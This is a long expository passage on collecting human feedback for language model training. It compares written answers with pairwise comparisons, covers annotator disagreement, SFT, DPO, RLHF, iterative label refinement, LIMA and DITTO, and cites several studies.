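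Keeping only the verdicts closest to each other raises agreement whether or not it removes mistakes. If five people tossed coins to choose between two answers, at least three would always match. Keeping only those three would produce perfect agreement but no information about which answer is better. The effect is much weaker in HelpSteer2, which averaged 3.4 annotators per item, but the raw agreement of 0.489 is still the better guide to how much people agreed.

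Filtered data may still be better to train on. A Llama 3 reward model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The same base model scored 73.9% after training on Anthropic's data, which is about ten times larger. Reliability is only one possible reason for the difference, since HelpSteer2's answers came from newer models and its annotators rated five separate qualities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites an earlier team that generally gained nothing from excluding low-confidence comparisons.

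### Why do people disagree?

Converting agreement into bits treats every disagreement as an annotator's mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption using the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They ignored pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about the winner in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

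The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 such pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test how consistently they could apply the list. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
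| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

One unclear request told the model to pretend to be a database server. The first answer described the server in the first person, and the second displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so two annotators can disagree without either being wrong.

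Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence over 75% of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) infers that fewer than 25% are pure annotation errors, such as careless clicks or misread instructions, but Zhang's study does not quite establish this. The errors in its table are mistakes in the answers, which some annotators missed or considered minor. The researchers also assigned causes after the fact, so a careless click on a long answer next to a short one could look like a difference in taste. They agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with an unweighted kappa just below 0.6.

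Experts also disagree with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces their disagreements about the safety of mental-health replies to different clinical philosophies. Averaging the ratings cannot resolve these differences.

People are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores the same person gave on similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts. In the PluriHarms dataset, the share was about a third. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, but with this much variation it is hard to assume that every disagreement between two people reflects a difference in settled values.

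When annotators disagree, what a developer should do depends on the cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or removing annotators who do not follow the instructions, but rewriting the instructions if they do not make clear which label is right. For example, retraining people will not help if the instructions never specified how long an answer should be.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether annotators should agree depends on their role. If they apply a developer's policy to new cases or report facts, they should converge, and the developer can reasonably treat disagreement as noise. If they represent the range of public opinion, or have the authority to decide how a model should behave, there is no reason to expect much agreement. In that case, a 60–40 split is the information the developer wants, and $q$ has no clear meaning.

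Standard reward models lose information about where annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that these models favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every annotator's verdict instead of the majority's. A language model trained on such scores may therefore learn one group's taste as if everyone shared it. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores were better at identifying the divided pairs. But many developers could not check for such divisions, since major public datasets often contain only one verdict per pair or a merged one.

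### Are written answers more reliable?

The agreement rates above all concern judgements, so the reputation of written answers for quality is partly untested. Good answers can differ in wording, so a developer who wanted a comparable figure would have to commission at least two answers to each prompt and pay someone to judge whether both were acceptable. That judgement would have all the problems described above. The second answer would also look like a waste of money, since SFT needs only one per prompt.

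Variation between writers affects the model even if every answer is good. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the mix of answers in the data. If 70% of writers use a bulleted list for a certain kind of question and 30% use prose, the model learns to produce lists about 70% of the time. Similarly, if one writer in ten makes the same factual mistake, the model learns to give that mistake some probability.

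Reviewers miss some mistakes. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) cites a finding that ChatGPT training data contained flaws even where reviewers had rated it "flawless". The earlier estimate of 65 bits for a typical InstructGPT answer included any such errors, and developers can't use any published agreement rate to work out how much to subtract.

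Writers may also paste in a chatbot's output. The text may be good, but the developer has paid human rates for synthetic data, and the answers will share one model's patterns. Consistency checks could make this worse, because two writers who use the same chatbot will look unusually reliable.

The usual safeguards check the writers more than their answers. When Ye and colleagues hired people to write answers, they banned search engines and ChatGPT and inserted three easy questions, such as how much someone who charges $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. These questions catch careless workers, but someone using a chatbot could answer most of them correctly.

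Developers could also grade human-written answers alongside model-written ones. People wrote 5.9% of the answers in HelpSteer2, and annotators rated them under the same guidelines as the rest. InstructGPT's reward model also scored the contractors' answers, but the team used the average of those scores only to set the zero point of the model's scale.

### What happens when both kinds of data are unreliable?

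Ye and colleagues compared the effects of errors in written answers and in comparisons by deliberately making both unreliable. In most of their experiments, small language models stood in for fallible people. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of a dataset and had it answer the other half, where it made some mistakes. They also trained a version of it to choose between two answers, which it did imperfectly. They then trained a larger model with SFT on the flawed answers, followed by several rounds of DPO on the flawed comparisons.

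The team tried this on maths word problems, database queries and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe requests. The small models had 2 or 7 billion parameters and the large ones 7 or 70 billion. In all four combinations of task and model, the larger model did better after SFT than the small model that had written its training answers. One likely reason is that a model giving its most probable answer can avoid mistakes found in only a minority of its training answers. But the larger model still did much worse than the same model trained on correct answers, so SFT on the small model's answers gave only part of the benefit.

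DPO added little or nothing to that and sometimes made the model worse. When a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one on the maths problems, accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four. Those runs used only the 15% of comparisons in which the smaller model was most confident in its judgement. With all the comparisons, accuracy after one round was 32%.

When the team replaced the small judge with one that always chose correctly, DPO did improve the model, even though SFT had still used flawed answers. The unreliable comparisons were therefore a large part of the problem. They seem to have made it hard to set $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty let the model learn the judge's mistakes, but a strong one kept it too close to the starting model to unlearn the errors from SFT.

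The team tried three versions of DPO designed for noisy comparisons, but none solved this. The best reached 35.3% after four rounds. Some of these methods, like the conversion to bits, assume that verdicts flip at random, but a small model or a hurried person tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake.

The team's alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses comparisons to repair the written answers:

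1. Split the prompts and their current answers into two halves, and train a separate model on each half with SFT.
2. Have each model answer the prompts it did not train on, so that it cannot simply repeat answers it has memorised.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the current one.
4. Replace the current answer if the judge prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
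5. Train a new model from the original base model on the repaired dataset, then repeat.

In this method, a person chooses which complete answer the model will imitate, so one bit of judgement selects the target for every token. A wrong judgement adds at most one bad answer to the dataset, and a later round can remove it.

Ye and colleagues argue that the data will improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. Strictly, this also depends on the new answers. Let $A$ be the share of prompts for which only the new answer is correct, and $B$ the share for which only the old one is. With a judge of accuracy $q$, and leaving aside the 15% limit, the share of correct answers changes by

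$$qA - (1-q)B.$$

A judge who is right 75% of the time therefore improves the data as long as $B$ is less than three times $A$. For new answers from a model that outperforms its training data, $B$ should be well below that limit. The judge is still necessary, because replacing answers without comparing them made the models worse on every task.

Refinement beat DPO in all four settings. In the maths setting above, it reached 36.5% accuracy after one round, 38.5% after three and 37.9% after four. These gains are modest, but DPO's accuracy fell over the same rounds. The choice of pairs does not explain the difference, since DPO still declined when the team trained it on comparisons between new answers and the original ones.

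The team then replaced the small models with people working under time pressure. Online workers wrote 1,000 answers to everyday requests, spending one to two minutes on each, and spent 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. Each method used 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on these data and used GPT-4o to judge the results.

DPO did help here, unlike in the simulations. The model improved quickly and then levelled off when the penalty was weak, and improved slowly when it was strong. Refinement gave larger and steadier gains. Some of the written answers were plainly wrong. Asked to explain the term "random forest", one worker described an unmapped area of woodland, and another worker later replaced this with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method. In both rounds, for more than 20% of the prompts, workers were at least moderately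 confident that the model's answer was better.

These results most resembled the simulations in which the comparisons were reliable but the written answers were not. People in a hurry therefore seem to judge answers to everyday requests better than they write them, even with half the time. Ye and colleagues caution that time pressure may be a poor substitute for real difficulty. They add that they tested only DPO, and that RLHF with a separate reward model might cope better with unreliable comparisons.

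## Why did training on comparisons improve on training on written answers?

Between 2020 and 2023, teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta found that training on comparisons could make models better than training on written answers had. Their experiments made a strong practical case for preference fine-tuning, but did not show why it worked, because most of them changed several other things along with the kind of data.

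### The early experiments

OpenAI began with a single task, summarising Reddit posts. Users there often add a short summary, known as a TL;DR, to a long post. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and used them for SFT. Paid annotators then made almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries, which the team used for RLHF.

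Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those Reddit posters had written of their own posts 61% of the time. For an SFT model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. When both models had 6.7 billion parameters, annotators gave the top mark of seven to 45% of the RLHF model's summaries and 20% of the SFT model's, compared with 23% of the posters'. The RLHF model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although it had been fine-tuned only on Reddit posts.

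The RLHF models did better partly because they wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After an adjustment for length, annotators still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

A bigger problem is that more care went into the comparisons than into the written summaries. Reddit users wrote the summaries for their own purposes, while annotators whom the researchers trained and monitored spent thousands of paid hours on the comparisons. For a fair test, the researchers would have had to spend as many hours collecting high-quality written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but found such a baseline too expensive.

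In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) studied the narrower question of which kind of training makes a model better at recognising the better of two answers. Using pairs of a good and a bad answer, they trained one model to imitate only the good answers and another, a reward model, to score the good answer in each pair above the bad one. In the test, they took the imitation model's choice to be the answer to which it gave the higher average log-probability per token. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

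Reward models did much better than imitation on tasks where quality was a matter of degree, such as summarization, and their lead often grew with model size. The two did about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong, as with computer code that passes or fails its tests. Askell and colleagues suggest that imitation does worse on tasks with many levels of quality because developers must either train on only the very best answers, which leaves little data, or have the model imitate many mediocre ones.

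This experiment measured how well models judge answers, and a model that judges well may still write poor answers. The experiment is also not independent of OpenAI's result, because the summary pairs came from Stiennon's dataset. On the coding task, the imitation model started unusually strong because it had already been trained on a lot of similar Python code.

InstructGPT extended the approach to general requests. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred its answers to those of the largest SFT model 73.4% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the contractors who produced that data.

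But the prompts also differed between the stages, since contractors wrote most of the SFT prompts and customers wrote most of the later ones. The test prompts also came from customers, so the later stages gave the model much more practice at the kind of request contractors would judge it on. The team had evidence that the kind of prompt matters. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and both models did slightly worse than the one fine-tuned on fewer than 13,000 prompts with contractors' answers. The team believes one reason is that the public tasks were unlike what customers asked for.

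The team used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, so the SFT baseline had already benefited a little from comparisons. The measured gain from training on comparisons may therefore be slightly too small.

Meta's Llama 2 team is the clearest example of researchers coming to favour comparisons over written answers. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) recall in *LLAMA 2* that many of them at first preferred written answers for their "denser signal". Results improved when they replaced millions of public examples with a smaller, better set of their own. They then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the SFT model and found that the model's were often as good. They stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 and put more effort into comparisons, gathering more than 1.4 million.

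Five rounds of RLHF followed. From the third round, the team's own reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT. GPT-4, which was less likely to be biased towards Meta's model, gave the final version a win rate of more than 60%. But the team published no scores for its check of 180 answers, and it did not run a controlled comparison by training another model on more written answers. Its decision to stop collecting written answers rested on a reasonable judgement about where effort would be most useful.

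### Two changes at once

InstructGPT, Llama 2 and the Reddit experiment all set SFT on written answers against a model that had also been through RLHF on comparisons. That changes the data and the training method together. One can combine them in other ways:

| Data from people | Train directly on the records | Fit a reward model, then train on the model's own answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written answers | SFT | Inverse reinforcement learning |
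| Comparisons | DPO | RLHF |

Moving from SFT to RLHF changes both the data and the training method. To find out what each contributes, a researcher would have to change one while holding the other fixed.

Llama 2 also shows that the loss itself may not be the important difference. Until the fourth round, the team's version of RLHF was *rejection sampling*. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on human comparisons picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on that answer much as in ordinary SFT. The model was still imitating answers, but now a model wrote them and the reward model selected them.

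### Is judging easier than writing?

Touvron and colleagues argue that the skill of the best annotators limits a model that imitates written answers. They suggest that comparisons might take a model further because people can usefully compare answers that are better than any they could write, just as many people can tell that a painting is good without being able to paint.

Selecting the best of a model's own answers can by itself raise quality. If the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, the better of two answers will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the model's average, and the best of nine will be about 1.5 above it. A judge who picks the better of two answers only 75% of the time still gains half as much, 0.28, if the errors are equally common on close and lopsided pairs. A developer can train the model towards the selected answers and then repeat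 the process with the improved model.

The Reddit results fit this account, since the RLHF models beat the human summaries and the SFT models did not. The experiment by Ye and colleagues also fits, because people in a hurry seemed to judge everyday answers better than they wrote them. Stiennon and colleagues expected the advantage to be largest on tasks where writing a good answer takes a lot of skill or time.

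Judges also have limits. Askell and colleagues had online workers hold conversations with pairs of models and choose the more helpful and honest reply. The models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally good, and suspected that workers with only brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly could not tell them apart.

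*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports significant gains when people evaluated summaries with the help of a model's critiques, even though the task was not hard for them. The evaluators must therefore have been missing faults without that help. Comparisons lose much of this advantage over written answers when people cannot see what is wrong with an answer.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

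Supervised fine-tuning never shows a model an answer to avoid. It also discourages a harmless synonym of the annotator's word in the same way as a false claim. Stiennon and colleagues list this equal treatment as a weakness of imitation, and note that the model also learns from poor written answers as well as good ones. A comparison between two of the model's own answers can penalise a fault that the model actually has.

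No human writer would think to correct some of those faults. For example, a language model might imply that it can book a flight. Askell and colleagues, who give this example, argue that a model cannot become honest about its own abilities just by imitating a humble and honest expert, because the expert has different abilities.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities learned through SFT could be used to judge quality. On pairs of summaries written by their RLHF models, annotators chose the summary to which the SFT model assigned a higher probability no more than half the time, no better than guessing. Using a larger SFT model did not reliably help. The reward models' choices matched the annotators' 62% of the time. The reward models were also sensitive to small but important changes. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter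 reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

Touvron and colleagues emphasise the worst answers, to which a reward model quickly learns to give low scores. The exact solution to the RLHF goal multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so these answers could become much rarer. If a tenth of the model's answers are poor and score two points below the rest, training to the optimum with $\beta = 0.5$ would reduce their share to about 0.2%.

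Suppressing rare errors cannot fully explain the Reddit results. In their final evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues generated text from every model by taking the most probable token at each step. This already suppresses most of an SFT model's rare errors, yet the RLHF models still clearly outperformed the SFT models.

A model's mistakes also change as it improves. Touvron and colleagues gathered new comparisons every week, using answers from recent versions of the model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar kinds of answer. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model heavily to maximize an early reward model's scores, without such updates, its summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model tended to score summaries higher when people liked them less.

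### Do errors build up?

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the annotator's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from its own. If it makes a mistake that no annotator would make, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training answers, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

The effect grows quickly with length. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the answer off track, and the answer never recovers. On average, about 41 tokens will be off track in a 300-token answer and about 149 in a 600-token answer, or 3.6 times as many. If slips had no effect on later tokens, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.6. RLHF scores complete answers that the model has written, so it can discourage slips that lead to bad endings.

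Compounding error probably explains little of Stiennon and colleagues' result. Their task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, and at the slip rate above, only about one token in such a summary would be off track. They expected their method to be particularly useful for long texts because errors compound.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) also raises a theoretical objection to the standard argument for practice, which is that a learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. A learner driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back, but a language model can only add tokens, so a false sentence stays in the answer. This weakens the analogy with driving, although feedback might still teach the model to avoid such errors or to correct them afterwards.

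The best evidence so far that compounding error matters is the Thinking Machines experiment, in which a student model learned far more efficiently from grades on its own solutions than from SFT on another model's solutions. The experiment used no human comparisons. If compounding error is important, the remedy is to train the model on its own answers, and comparisons help mainly because RLHF does this. DPO on pairs written by other models would not provide that remedy.

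### Can imitation teach a model to invent facts?

In 2023, John Schulman and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg each argued that written answers can teach a model to make things up. Suppose an annotator writes that a little-known novelist was born in 1871. SFT teaches the model to report what it knows if it learned that date from its earlier training text, and to produce an exact date without any basis if it didn't. The annotator cannot tell which lesson the model will learn, because the sentence is the same in both cases.

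A reward does not have this problem, at least in principle. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points if it answers, which is above zero only when $p$ is more than 75%. Training for this reward therefore encourages the model to answer when it is likely to be right and otherwise to admit ignorance. Nobody has to find out in advance what the model knows. But the judges do have to notice wrong answers and prefer an admission of ignorance to them, and the crowdworkers who liked replies with dead web links suggest that they often will not.

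Experiments support the part of the argument about imitation. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. Written answers are still the most direct way to teach a model a fact such as a shop's 45-day return period, but teaching it many such facts may make it less reliable about other things.

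Later work suggests how this happens. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. If those answers were confident and specific, the model's answers will be too. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of the answer even in unrelated contexts.

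Kang's finding also suggests a remedy within SFT. Before fine-tuning, a developer could ask the model each question several times and, where the model keeps getting it wrong, replace the annotator's answer with "I don't know". The model would then learn by imitation to be cautious about unfamiliar questions. So the problem may come less from using written answers than from writing them without checking what the model knows.

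A related problem can arise even in summarization, where the model is given the facts it needs. Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written reference summary. They examined 20 cases in which the preference was strong, and in 10 of them the reference contained information that was not in the article. The references came from the "highlights" that news sites publish beside their articles. A model trained to imitate them learns to add details that the article does not support.

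None of these experiments tested whether comparisons keep a model from making up information. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks where it should have used only the text supplied, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning, so the difference could come from the written answers, the comparisons, or both.

### Why should a reward model help at all?

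It is not obvious why the reward model in RLHF would help. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, and DPO can train the language model on the same comparisons directly. By the data-processing inequality, training a reward model first cannot add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove the stronger result that, under ideal conditions, both methods produce the same model.

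The simplest version leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, the entropy $H(\pi)$. Training directly on comparisons then amounts to using the language model's own log-probability as the score of an answer. Call the model that best fits the comparisons $\hat\pi$, so that its score for an answer is $\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. If reinforcement learning uses this score as the reward, its goal is

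$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi) \;=\; \max_\pi\; -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. The best $\pi$ is therefore $\hat\pi$, which direct training had already produced. The proof assumes that training always reaches the optimum and that the reward model can represent exactly the same set of scores as the language model. With some further assumptions, RLHF with a reference model gives the same result as DPO.

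In practice, the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned models from the open Pythia family on the Reddit summarization task, using the same starting model, human comparisons, algorithm and settings for both. The *offline* route was ordinary DPO on the comparisons. For the *online* route, they trained a reward model on the comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. The online models did better, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data.

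The researchers then tested possible explanations:

- Extra training was not the reason, because both routes took the same number of steps.
- A better penalty for moving away from the starting model could not explain the gap either, since both routes used the same one.
- If a larger number of self-written pairs made learning easier, adding more should have helped. Nearly tripling the data with new prompts made almost no difference.
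- Reward models might have gained more from varied data. But when all the pairs came from one SFT model, with GPT-4o as the judge, an online round still improved the model trained with offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues do not claim to have ruled these factors out completely, but they favour the explanation that a rule for recognising good answers is often simpler than a rule for producing them. For example, checking a path through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a reward model can learn the checking rule from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only language models that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all language models.

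Two of their measurements support this. Separate reward models predicted unseen verdicts better than scores based on a language model's token probabilities, even with the same starting point and data. Recognising a good summary also does not seem to need as big a model as writing one. At picking the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the language model did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

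This version of the gap between judging and writing concerns models, so it could exist even if annotators wrote as well as they judged. The experiments are careful, but they cover one task and one family of fairly weak models. RLHF and DPO also both used comparisons, so the results explain RLHF's advantage over DPO but cannot show that comparisons are better than written answers.

### How much of the advantage comes from comparisons?

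Some of the improvement can come from using a stronger model for the comparisons than for the written answers. Developers often use models instead of people both to write the answers for SFT and to judge the comparisons. Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found that much of the gain from AI feedback vanished when a stronger model wrote the SFT answers. If a weak model writes the answers and a strong one judges the comparisons, the comparisons introduce the strong model's knowledge for the first time.

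Written answers and comparisons can also differ in quality when both come from people. The Reddit experiment compared training on casual summaries by unpaid users with training on the judgments of trained annotators, and better writers might have narrowed the gap. This objection is weaker for Llama 2, whose team paid for written answers, selected them for quality and still found that the model could often match them. A developer in that position may not be able to find better human writers.

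The other challenge concerns the training method. *Inverse reinforcement learning* extracts a reward from written answers without human comparisons. The developer assumes that the written answers are close to the best possible and looks for a reward under which they would be. To do this, the developer can have the language model answer the same prompts, train a reward model to score the written answers above the language model's, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. The developer can repeat the process as the language model improves.

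The usual argument for doing this is that, as in the maze example, a simple reward may be easier to learn than the behaviour it leads to. Swamy and colleagues cite four studies in which SFT methods that also used the model's own answers beat ordinary SFT. If training on written answers can be improved this way, then part of RLHF's advantage over SFT in the early experiments came from the training method rather than the comparisons.

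The model's own answers do not help automatically, though. A method called SPIN treats each written answer as the winner over one by the model and then trains as in DPO. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified version, in which every pair has equal weight, makes exactly the same average update as SFT. The push away from the model's own answers averages out to nothing:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

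The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so the model cannot make all its answers less likely at once. Any benefit of the full method over SFT must come from weighting some pairs more than others, which stops the terms from cancelling.

Another weakness of learning rewards from written answers is that a reward model can succeed by recognising human prose, whatever its quality, if people wrote all the winning answers and a model wrote all the losing ones. Askell and colleagues avoided this in their coding experiment by using model-written code for both the correct and the incorrect attempts.

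Inverse reinforcement learning also fails when the model's answer is better than the human's. In Stiennon's dataset, about 28,000 of the comparisons were between a Reddit user's summary and a model's, and annotators could choose either. Inverse reinforcement learning would have treated the user's summary as better every time.

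## How should a fixed budget be divided between the two?

Most developers buy both kinds of data, because preference fine-tuning usually follows SFT. They have to decide how many written answers to buy before spending the rest of the budget on comparisons. In 2023 one experiment seemed to suggest that about a thousand written answers would be enough, and that a developer might not need comparisons.

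### A thousand good answers

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts with answers, using ordinary SFT and no comparisons. Most of the answers were already on the internet: 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 in a uniform, helpful tone and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

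LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", but its dataset was small only in its number of examples. Its answers total about 685,000 tokens, more than the roughly 560,000 in InstructGPT's 12,725 written answers. LIMA's wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of comparisons, and preferred LIMA's or saw no clear difference in the other 43%. LIMA won or tied in 58% of comparisons with Google's Bard and 65% of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, and rated half as excellent and six as failures.

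Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users. They call this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. If it is right, a developer needs few written answers, because a model can learn a style from few examples.

Some of their smaller experiments fit the hypothesis. Adding 30 example conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the scores ChatGPT gave its answers, while filtering the same source for quality raised those scores by half a point on a six-point scale.

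However, LIMA is poor evidence about the value of comparisons. DaVinci003 started from a different base model, so RLHF may have had little to do with its loss to LIMA. The only model tested against LIMA that shared its base model was trained on 52,000 instruction examples and no comparisons. LIMA's win over that model suggests that careful selection matters more than quantity, but nobody trained LIMA further on comparisons to see what they would add. Zhou and colleagues also warn that carefully chosen examples take a lot of mental effort to write, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial models. After training on 13 examples about safety, it responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

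### Does performance level off?

A year later, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable results: maths, coding, following precise instructions, and questions that take several steps of reasoning. They fine-tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples per task. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

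$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, every doubling would raise the score by about 15% of its current value. But each doubling needs twice as many new examples as the one before, so the tenth would cost 512 times as much as the first. Under such a law, more written answers always help, but at some point the money will probably do more good elsewhere.

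The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. So the hypothesis seems roughly right about style, but too broad as a claim about everything fine-tuning does.

They found a likely reason why LIMA's evaluation had missed this. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems with solutions. On a maths test, the first model got 14.7% of the answers right and the second got 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their responses, it nevertheless preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. A developer who divides a budget by win rate alone could therefore stop buying answers far too early. On the multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o usually preferred the more accurate model.

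Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using different definitions. They propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For a model with parameters $\theta$, they look for the shortest program $\mathsf{P}$, including any examples it contains, that reaches a score of at least $\delta$ on task $T$:

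$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{\mathsf{P}}\{\text{length}(\mathsf{P}) : \text{score}_T(\mathsf{P}_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

In these terms, the hypothesis holds that this length is small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about as many as ten 300-token written answers contain, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of a single photograph, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

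These lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist, but they explain how LIMA and its critics could both be right. A little information produces most of the improvement, and the last few points of performance may require a great deal. The first few hundred written answers are therefore probably the best value, but it is unclear what to buy after that.

### Four emails against five hundred comparisons

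The case for written answers is strongest when a model has to match one person's taste. DITTO, a method that Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, designed for this purpose, needs fewer than ten examples of the person's writing. It makes comparisons out of them without asking anyone to judge anything:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly with SFT on the person's written answers.
2. Have the model answer the same prompts several times.
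3. Record each of the person's answers as the winner over each of the model's.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2.

Pairing each of seven human-written answers with ten model answers in each of four rounds would give 280 pairs. In the training mix, 70% of the pairs compare the person's answer with the current model's, and 20% compare it with an earlier version's. The other 10% rank a later version's answer above an earlier version's, on the assumption that the model is improving.

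The extra pairs contain no new information about the person, because they all derive from the same few answers. But they show the model which patterns in its own output to avoid. DITTO is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and it assumes that the human answer is always better. That assumption is much safer here than with Reddit summaries, because the goal is to match a particular person's writing, and that person's own answers are the best examples of it.

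Swamy and colleagues proved that a simplified SPIN makes the same updates as SFT, but their proof depends on the losing answers coming from the current model. Some of DITTO's pairs use older answers, which may partly explain why it does better. When Shaikh and colleagues removed those pairs, the win rate fell from 70.1% to 63.6%. When they generated all the model's answers at the start instead of every round, it fell to 57.3%.

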